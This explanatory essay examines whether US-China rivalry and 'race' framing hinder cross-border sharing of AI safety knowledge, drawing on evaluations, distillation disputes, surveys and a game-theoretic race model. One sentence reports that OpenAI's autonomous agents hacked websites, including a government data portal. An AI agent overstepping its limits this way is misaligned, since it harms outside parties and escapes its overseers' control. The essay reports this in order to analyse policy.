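# Nationalism and "us versus them" framing as barriers to sharing AI safety knowledge across borders

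## What AI safety knowledge is and how it crosses borders

AI safety knowledge is what people know about testing AI systems for danger, preventing harm from them and learning from their failures. It is distinct from capability, which is what an AI system can do, safely or not. Researchers in many countries produce safety knowledge. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are mostly American, with Chinese companies some months behind. The two countries' governments treat each other as rivals. Scientists, officials and companies disagree about whether that rivalry keeps people from sharing safety knowledge, and about how much harm results if it does.

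Safety knowledge is harder to separate from capability in practice than in theory. If a test shows that a model can break into a corporate network, the result helps its maker decide what to guard against but also helps criminals choose a model. Knowledge that can be used for both protection and harm is called dual-use, and much of the dispute is over how much safety knowledge is dual-use.

### The main kinds

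Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In July 2026 two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. The two bodies published the results online a week after the model's release. Public institutes often publish their results but hold back some of the questions, because a developer who has the questions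 can train a model to pass. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, included a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor them for misbehaviour. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The general idea is published, but companies tend to keep the working details private. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. They do this to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the output of a stronger one. It also prevents outside researchers from studying the full reasoning for signs of danger.

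An incident report describes a failure or near-failure so that others can avoid it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. A count of known incidents doesn't explain them in a way that another company's engineers could use, and nobody outside the companies can count the near-failures they never mention. Companies publish some incident reports and keep others private, and it is hard to say in what proportion.

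Release rules specify what a developer must establish before it lets the public use a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish such rules, and several have done so. The rules are therefore mostly public, but companies publish only part of the evidence they use to decide whether to release a particular model.

Another kind is basic research into why AI systems fail. In 2013, researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere published a paper showing that an image-recognition system can mislabel a picture after changes too small for the eye to notice. Academics publish nearly all work like this because their careers depend on publishing. Across the five kinds, the closer knowledge is to a commercial product, the less of it tends to become public.

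### The channels

Researchers share most basic research through papers and conferences, and a paper needs no personal contact between author and reader. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours engagement with China, observes that Chinese AI researchers still cite and build on American work even as they co-write fewer papers with Americans. But papers leave out a lot, such as failed attempts or the knack of getting a test to run properly.

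People who move take that sort of knowledge with them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research finding that 87 of every 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. A few who did go back matter a great deal, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Across all fields, however, more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have left for it each year since 2018, according to the Quincy Institute.

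Openly released models are a channel that older sciences lack. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produced, and run it on their own machines, so foreign researchers can experiment without asking permission. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, whereas the leading American companies mostly do not. *Open-weight models*, a series from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People who defend or attack browsers in any country can learn from that result. To repeat the experiment on a closed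 American model, a Chinese researcher would have to use the company's own service, on the company's terms.

Public institutes also run joint tests. For example, the institutes of two allied governments together assessed Kimi K3, a model from a company in a rival country. Testing jointly with a rival would be more demanding, because each side would have to let the other see how it tests.

Unofficial dialogue, known to diplomats as Track 2, brings together experts who do not represent their governments, so they can speculate or admit to a problem without committing their governments to anything. Talks between governments are slower but have more authority. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to open a line of communication for AI incidents.

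AI knowledge also crosses borders by informal or covert routes, and ChinaTalk mentions blog posts, spies, distillation and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. These routes mostly serve people seeking capabilities. Fewer people try to steal safety knowledge, so its spread depends more on someone choosing to share it.

### Nationalism, xenophobia and us-versus-them framing

Nationalism in science and technology means putting one's own nation's interest and standing first. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, uses "AI nationalism" to mean the policies governments use to build up AI at home. Some of these policies, such as export controls on advanced chips and incentives for high-speed computing that foreign firms cannot claim, discriminate against foreigners, intentionally or not. Aaronson finds that most countries have not adopted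 such policies. Those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI, such as the United States, China and the members of the European Union. India has called control of its own data non-negotiable, and a European commissioner, Thierry Breton, said that European data would go to European companies "in priority". The Quincy Institute writes of "scientific nationalism" in both the United States and China, where people have come to see research exchange as a security threat.

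Xenophobia is fear or dislike of people because they are foreign or thought to be, so an American citizen with a Chinese surname can be its target. Xenophobia and nationalism can each exist without the other. A government may spend heavily to keep its country ahead in AI and still recruit half its scientists from abroad, and a member of a hiring committee may distrust foreigners without having any view on which country should lead.

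Us-versus-them framing describes AI as a contest between nations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In an early example from 2017, quoted by Aaronson, Vladimir Putin told Russians that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The American and Chinese governments have both said they intend to lead. Wanting to come first is nationalism, and it becomes us-versus-them framing when a country treats the other's progress as a loss in itself. Official American language often goes that far. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists assessing "adversary AI systems" among the centre's tasks. CAISI's job is therefore both to test Chinese models for danger and to track a competitor. Quincy's researchers describe a climate in China in which having American partners can damage a scientist's career. They compare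 it with the Cultural Revolution, when scientists who followed Western work were ostracised as "slaves to Western ideas".

People can use the "us versus them" framing without feeling hostile. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that since the mid-2010s mainly industry has invoked an American-Chinese arms race, and that it has done so to fend off regulation. Its examples of such regulation include a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022.

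### Three causes of silence

If a laboratory in California finds a way to make a model conceal what it is doing, and a laboratory in Beijing never hears of it, hostility between the two countries is one possible explanation. There are at least two others, and they call for different remedies.

Hostile attitudes lead people to cut foreign ties without being ordered to. For example, a researcher might drop a foreign colleague because the contact could look bad. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up a lawful activity because they fear suspicion or punishment. The Quincy Institute reports that some Chinese research groups now voluntarily avoid American partners, beyond what official restrictions require.

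Legal restrictions apply to people regardless of how they feel about foreigners. The United States controls exports of advanced chips. China began security reviews of certain data transfers abroad in 2022, and in 2023 it restricted the export of "important" data without clearly defining the term. A 2024 revision created exemptions, but Aaronson notes that some foreign firms still could not tell what "important data" meant. A vague rule can prevent more sharing than it prohibits, because a cautious lawyer will advise against sending things it may well allow.

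Commercial secrecy means that a company withholds knowledge from all competitors, whatever their nationality. According to the summary of the AI Index in Caixin Global, frontier models are the least transparent, and their makers hide training code and data. Anthropic, for example, conceals its models' reasoning from rivals in San Francisco as well as those in Hangzhou.

A rough way to separate the three causes is to check who else lacks the knowledge. If domestic competitors lack it too, commercial secrecy is probably enough to explain why it isn't shared, and friendlier relations between governments would change little. If only foreigners lack it, a law may be the reason, and if there is no such law, attitudes become the likelier explanation. Real cases mix the causes. For example, Anthropic hides its models' reasoning from everyone, but the extraction campaigns that ChinaTalk describes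 came from Chinese companies, and one campaign involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

Hostile attitudes can also become law, as they did with chip controls. According to Aaronson, governments in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere came to see Chinese technology as a security problem after China announced a plan in 2017 to build up its own AI industry. American companies had used talk of an arms race to argue for less regulation. The AI Now Institute traces how the same talk became an argument for subsidies, direct investment and, under the Biden administration, limits on exporting the most advanced chips, which were meant to hinder China. Those limits now bind even chip sellers who feel no hostility toward China. The framing was not the only cause, since China's methods included forced technology transfer, which a government could object to without hostility.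 The rules also cover hardware, which is a matter of capability, and they do not stop anyone from publishing a safety test. But the case shows that hostile talk can lead to legal restrictions, and the sharing of safety knowledge could come to be restricted in the same way.

### How close American and Chinese AI stand

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, but this compares China with the United States only indirectly, although many of the leading open models are Chinese. Comparing by country, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, while DeepSeek's own figures implied two; the model did worse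 on tests that DeepSeek had not selected, some of them private. CAISI has an official duty to advance American leadership, but its estimate is close to that of Epoch AI, which has no such duty. On hacking skills alone, Epoch AI in October put the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed ones. NDTV reports that UK AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models about level with closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, put the difference at just 3%, but that compares scores on a single benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4, and is a poor guide to the lag in months. By late November Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese model 47, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models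 may fall behind* suggested that the lag might grow to nine months. All of these figures cover only released models, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead for models that companies keep in-house. A lag of half a year or somewhat more seems a fair estimate.

With a lag that short, a danger that appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within a year or so, and each country has some stake in how well the other copes. People who agree on this still disagree about what to do. Some think hostile framing is the barrier, and that safety knowledge would flow much more freely if governments and institutions stopped treating foreign researchers as opponents. Others think rivals are right to guard what they know, because the rivalry is real and much of what is called safety knowledge would also strengthen the other side. A third group thinks countries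 can, in practice, separate the two kinds of knowledge well enough to share what makes AI safe while guarding what makes it capable.

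## The case that hostile framing is itself the barrier

Those who blame hostile framing claim that talk of a race changes what scientists, officials and companies do, even if the race is real. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers. They thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush toward powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

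Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, objects specifically to one version of the race story in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In that version, the winner gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could dominate every other country for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his account of what this version assumes, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI may one day make such a lead possible, but he considers it a fiction that the two countries are racing toward it.

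Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, who now runs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism". In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says that leaders who believe in a finish line nobody can see are left with a single rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". The second half of that rule would also stop people sharing safety knowledge, if they think of it as help. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which introduces a collection of essays from her project, Harding considers competition between nations inevitable but the arms-race framing counterproductive.

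Aaronson focuses more on policy than on talk. The "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies in her title enrich one country at others' expense and so invite retaliation. She argues that such AI policies may breach trade rules against discrimination and, over time, reduce trust among nations. Her evidence is about chips, data and subsidies, so it bears on safety knowledge only indirectly, through the trust people need before they admit a failure to a foreigner.

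### From race talk to weaker safeguards

The argument is that hostile framing first damages the reputation of anyone who shares. If AI is seen as a war, helping the enemy's engineers looks disloyal, even if the help is only a safety test. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2019) warned that the bar to sharing data and software would be much higher if the United States saw AI as an arms race. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in the arms-race story. Rhetoric aimed at a people rather than a government can put individual scientists under suspicion wherever they work.

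In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. Yet within days the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the Americans, and in September they agreed to hold them. Evidently a senior official can frame AI as a race and still negotiate. A young researcher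 who needs a visa or a grant has less freedom to cooperate despite such rhetoric. The Chinese research groups that avoid American partners without being told to, as the Quincy Institute describes, are better evidence than Bessent that hostile framing is itself the barrier.

The next step in the argument is that the other side responds in kind. American executives who warn about China are usually addressing Washington, but, as Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* observed in 2024, China "is an audience too". If its leaders come to believe that a country left behind in AI stays behind, they have a reason to race. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, whose first line announces a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things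 very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one remark, reported second-hand, but it describes American language weakening the people in China most likely to want an exchange.

There is less sign of a response from the Chinese state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Critics of the race story cite all this to show that the story is wrong, but it also complicates their claim that the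 story is self-fulfilling. American companies have been telling it since about 2017, and if Beijing still hasn't joined the race, the effect has been slow. The talk didn't start only on the American side either, since the American alarm followed China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

In the last step, each side builds with fewer safeguards. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor later vetoed it. When President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Rendall and colleagues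 expect a race to the bottom in both safety practices and regulation. If they are right, there will also be less safety knowledge to share, because companies that test less learn less about how their models fail.

These cases show people using China as an argument against safety rules, but not that the argument decided the outcome, since an investor in AI companies had reasons to oppose SB 1047 that were unrelated to China. Transformer's account isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because its author wrote the underlying study with him.

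### Why people give up gains to stay ahead

Harding's rule assumes that people will forgo a benefit to themselves to deny one to a rival. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, who published experiments on Bristol schoolboys in 1970 and 1971. He wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own group. In one experiment he showed 48 boys paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and told each one privately which painter's admirers he belonged with, but had actually assigned them at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group, had nothing to quarrel about, and would never meet as groups.

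Each boy then divided points, worth a little money, between one anonymous member of his own group and one of the other, but could not award any to himself. He did this by choosing one pair of numbers from a row of thirteen. One row ran from 7 for his own side and 1 for the other, through 13 each, up to 19 for his own side and 25 for the other. Each step from 19 and 25 toward 7 and 1 took one point from his own side and two from the other. A boy who only wanted the most points for his own group would pick 19 and 25, which also had the highest total, while a boy who wanted the biggest lead would pick 7 and 1, leaving his own side with twelve fewer points.

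On the whole, the boys gave up points for their own group to stay further ahead of the other, though most did not go to the extreme and fairness also influenced their choices. Choosing this way means treating a point for the other group as worse than the loss of half a point for one's own.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, argues that the AI race, whether real or only a narrative, makes dialogue between research groups less likely, and that people could turn it into cooperation only by giving up thinking in in-groups and out-groups. The experiments support part of this. If a label about paintings is enough to produce favouritism, nationality should be more than enough. But when David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues told participants in 1993 that their own payment was fixed, so that nobody in their group could return a favour, the favouritism disappeared.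 Some of what looks like a desire to beat the other group may therefore be an expectation that one's own side will reciprocate. Nations also differ from the groups in Tajfel's experiments, whose points couldn't be used to attack anyone. A government that trails in AI may have to worry about what the leader will do with its lead, and if the gap is dangerous, caring about it isn't a bias.

### What surveys show about the race frame

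The natural test would be to describe AI to some people as a race with China and to others without mentioning a race, then ask both groups about cooperation. Few experiments have done this. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, comes close. Some respondents read one of three versions of a short news article. One version said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could bring catastrophic war, and the third added to that warning an appeal from the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all. However, everyone had first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how the idea of a race itself affects views on cooperation. It can only compare the effects of different messages on people who already have that idea in mind.

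A much smaller experiment points away from the framing argument. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal write-up, describes how 42 people from an online channel of the rationalist forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, which may have made cooperation seem more likely to them. Fear of a rival can also be a reason to negotiate, but this experiment is barely evidence of that, because each group had only about 20 people, all from a community that worries about AI.

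Ordinary polls measure opinion without varying how the issue is framed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the American public broadly shares the White House's picture of a race for dominance. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found a partisan gap, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats calling U.S. leadership in AI important. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might then take the lead. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 voters a year earlier, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive. If race talk weakens safeguards, it probably does so through officials and lobbyists more than voters.

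*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international to national regulation of AI, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. People who favoured solving global problems together, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, were more inclined toward international rules. The Chinese and American publics, whose countries are cast as rivals in an AI race, were therefore the least keen on common rules. This fits the argument that hostile framing is a barrier, but self-interest would also explain it, since the countries that lead in AI have the most to give up.

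### A model of enmity and safety

If race talk does make each side mind the other's success more, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows what could follow. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

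A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader chooses safety level *s*, and the trailing team can respond in two ways. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*): the chance that the leader's AI is safe, times what a rival's safe AI is worth. Or it can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up the lead it must set its own safety below *s* − lead, so winning that way is worth at most *s* − lead. Overtaking pays only if

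*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the other team to overtake, so it chooses lead / *e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule and explain it without the algebra. The game also has stable outcomes with less safety, because a leader can't raise its precautions alone if the trailing team has already dropped most of its own. The teams stop at lead / *e* if they start out fully safe and cut back a little at a time, which is how the paper suggests a race might unfold.

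With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Lead / *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the leader is at 0.4, so the trailing team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by standing aside and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking. It therefore has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader were more careful, at 0.6, standing aside would be worth 0.3 and overtaking almost 0.4, and the leader would lose the race. The chance of disaster rises from zero to four in five across the three rows, although only the teams' feelings about each other differ and the technology and the lead stay the same.

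Armstrong and colleagues conclude that reducing enmity always reduces the risk. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging rival projects. This result supports those who blame framing, though in the formula doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity.

The percentages aren't forecasts, and some of the model's assumptions are strong. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that it assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything, which is close to the winner-takes-all story that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction. Finally, it takes enmity as given, so its results are the same whether *e* is high because of speeches or because of a sound judgement about what the rival would do with its AI. Whether better speeches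 would help depends heavily on which of these is the cause.

### When more information raises the danger

The same paper also finds that the danger can increase as teams know more about capabilities, which seems to count against sharing. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of 1 − 1/(2*e*) if nobody knows any team's capability (and zero if *e* is 0.5 or less), 1 − 2/(3(1 + *e*)) if each team knows only its own, and *e* − *e*²/3 if everyone knows both.

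| Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table, because teams that can't tell where they stand gain little by taking risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. When everyone knows everything, a close race makes the leader careless.

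But complete ignorance isn't realistic, because companies know what their own models can do, and institutes and newspapers rank them against their rivals every month. That leaves the last two columns, where openness about capability lowers the danger at low and moderate enmity and makes no difference at the maximum. If capability counts for more, ranging from 0 to 2, openness raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42% at full enmity and from 19% to 23% at *e* = 0.5. It still helps only at *e* = 0.2, where it lowers the chance from 12% to 10%. So people who want more openness between rivals have a reason to reduce the hostility first.

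The result also concerns knowledge of who is ahead rather than knowledge of how to make AI safe. The model leaves out safety knowledge, because a given amount of safety always lowers a team's score by the same amount, but it is easy to add. Suppose both teams learn a technique that halves this reduction, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. The trailing team must then give up twice as much safety to make up the same lead, and the leader can maintain a safety level of twice the lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A leader that kept the technique to itself would be at least as safe, because losing fewer points to precautions would add to its lead. But the model ends when the first team finishes. If the second team builds its own AI half a year later, whether it has the technique too matters to people everywhere.

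Some safety knowledge does reveal who is ahead, and there the objection still holds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of test results shared before a model is released, which could alert competitors to a coming product. They might then rush out their own and spend less time on safety. The British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of information, because the figures that gave network defenders a warning also showed how far Moonshot trailed the best American models. Since the model was already public, the results revealed less than they would have before its release. Developers could also limit what leaks by reporting only that a model has crossed some high threshold of danger, without giving its score. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that complete secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which rivals may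 need to reach an agreement.

### Whether the framing only describes a real contest

People may talk about an AI race because there is one. Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, both governments say they intend to lead, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded in 2018 that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". If the rhetoric only describes an existing rivalry, changing it will not end that rivalry.

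The common description of AI development as a race between the US and China is inaccurate. The Lowy commentary describes a pursuit but finds no clear end point and no prize for finishing first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts a Chinese strategy built around long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Funding differs too. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some claims about a race also lacked evidence. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Chinese companies have since come much closer to the frontier,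 however, so the claim may be less baseless now than it was in 2017.

Others accept that the contest is real and still think the framing makes it worse. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose view is set out in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), sees two races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. He thinks Washington leaves the companies unregulated largely because of the race with China, and he concludes that the two governments need an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs that motivate such a race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that these beliefs imply a race would be extremely dangerous, so even people who hold them shouldn't want one. A rival that expects to be overpowered has reason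 to fight first, and a country in a hurry may lose control of what it builds.

This answers the charge of naivety, but it changes the argument. Ferguson, Katzke and Futerman want governments to manage a real conflict of interest, whereas Harding hopes to shrink the conflict by describing it differently. In the model, Harding's remedy can reduce any part of *e* that comes from talk. If a Chinese lead in AI would in fact leave Taiwan or Japan open to coercion, or an American lead would do the same to China, the rest of *e* comes from what each country could do to the other, and changing the vocabulary won't reduce it.

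## The case for guarding knowledge from rivals

Officials who want to guard knowledge from a rival country usually start with what that country has already done. American officials cite spying and Chinese companies' copying of American models, while Chinese officials cite American limits on the chips Chinese companies can buy. Both governments say they are reacting more to the other's actions than to its rhetoric.

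### Spying, forced transfer and copied models

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he had secret ties to two Chinese technology companies. The US Trade Representative had already concluded in 2018 that China used joint-venture rules and licensing to pressure foreign companies to hand over technology.

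Most of the accusations made in 2026 concern distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a memorandum that entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes his promise to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced a bill to name those responsible and allow sanctions against them. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

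*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. It named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a customer is, and spread their requests over many accounts and providers. The agencies thought the Chinese government "likely" knew, which is a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders. The advisory also contains an inconsistency, because it dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 among the models, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

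Copying may help Chinese companies a great deal. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. That should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese companies close half of that lead, though there is little evidence for this second figure. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the security agencies also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and hacking capabilities for use against the United States and its allies.

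China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Many do, and the American agencies themselves call the technique legitimate. They object to the false accounts and the evasion of controls. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress. That unease may well explain some of the intensity of Washington's campaign, but it doesn't refute the evidence about the accounts.

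### Stolen capability and misused safety knowledge

Ding took information about hardware and the software that runs it. The American agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying skills such as legal work and writing, Moonshot of copying software engineering and mathematics, and Alibaba of copying customer-service dialogue, among other things. All of this concerns capability, and none of the accusations involves a Chinese company taking a safety test or monitoring method and using it to do harm. These cases are good reasons to protect chip designs, model weights and access to the models, but very weak reasons to withhold safety knowledge.

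Defenders of secrecy can reply that rivals have shared too little safety knowledge for anyone to have had much chance to misuse it. A state that did misuse it would also try to hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its smallpox weapons program while helping to eradicate the disease. So the lack of known cases of misuse is only weak evidence that sharing is safe.

Copying can also spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. K3's safeguards did not prevent the attacks in the British and American test. If the agencies are right about the training data, that is equally a reason to stop the copying and to want Moonshot's engineers to know more about safeguards.

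Defences against copying hide models' reasoning from outside researchers, and they hinder safety research in other ways too. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects copiers to find ways round them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts with very heavy use and to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A foreign researcher who sends a model thousands of dangerous requests to see which it refuses would look much like a copier, and might unknowingly publish results based on altered answers. A company could avoid this by giving known researchers separate access, but it would first have to trust them.

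### Whether a rival would give anything back

The reciprocity argument is that a country should share knowledge only if it gets something comparable in return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November 2026 that he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", and that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. But in the same speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He evidently doesn't think all safety knowledge should be withheld.

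Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful about how far cooperation can go. According to VOA, he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. A country that hopes to catch up has more to gain from learning its rival's methods than from revealing its own. McGuire still sees some use in talks, because they could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

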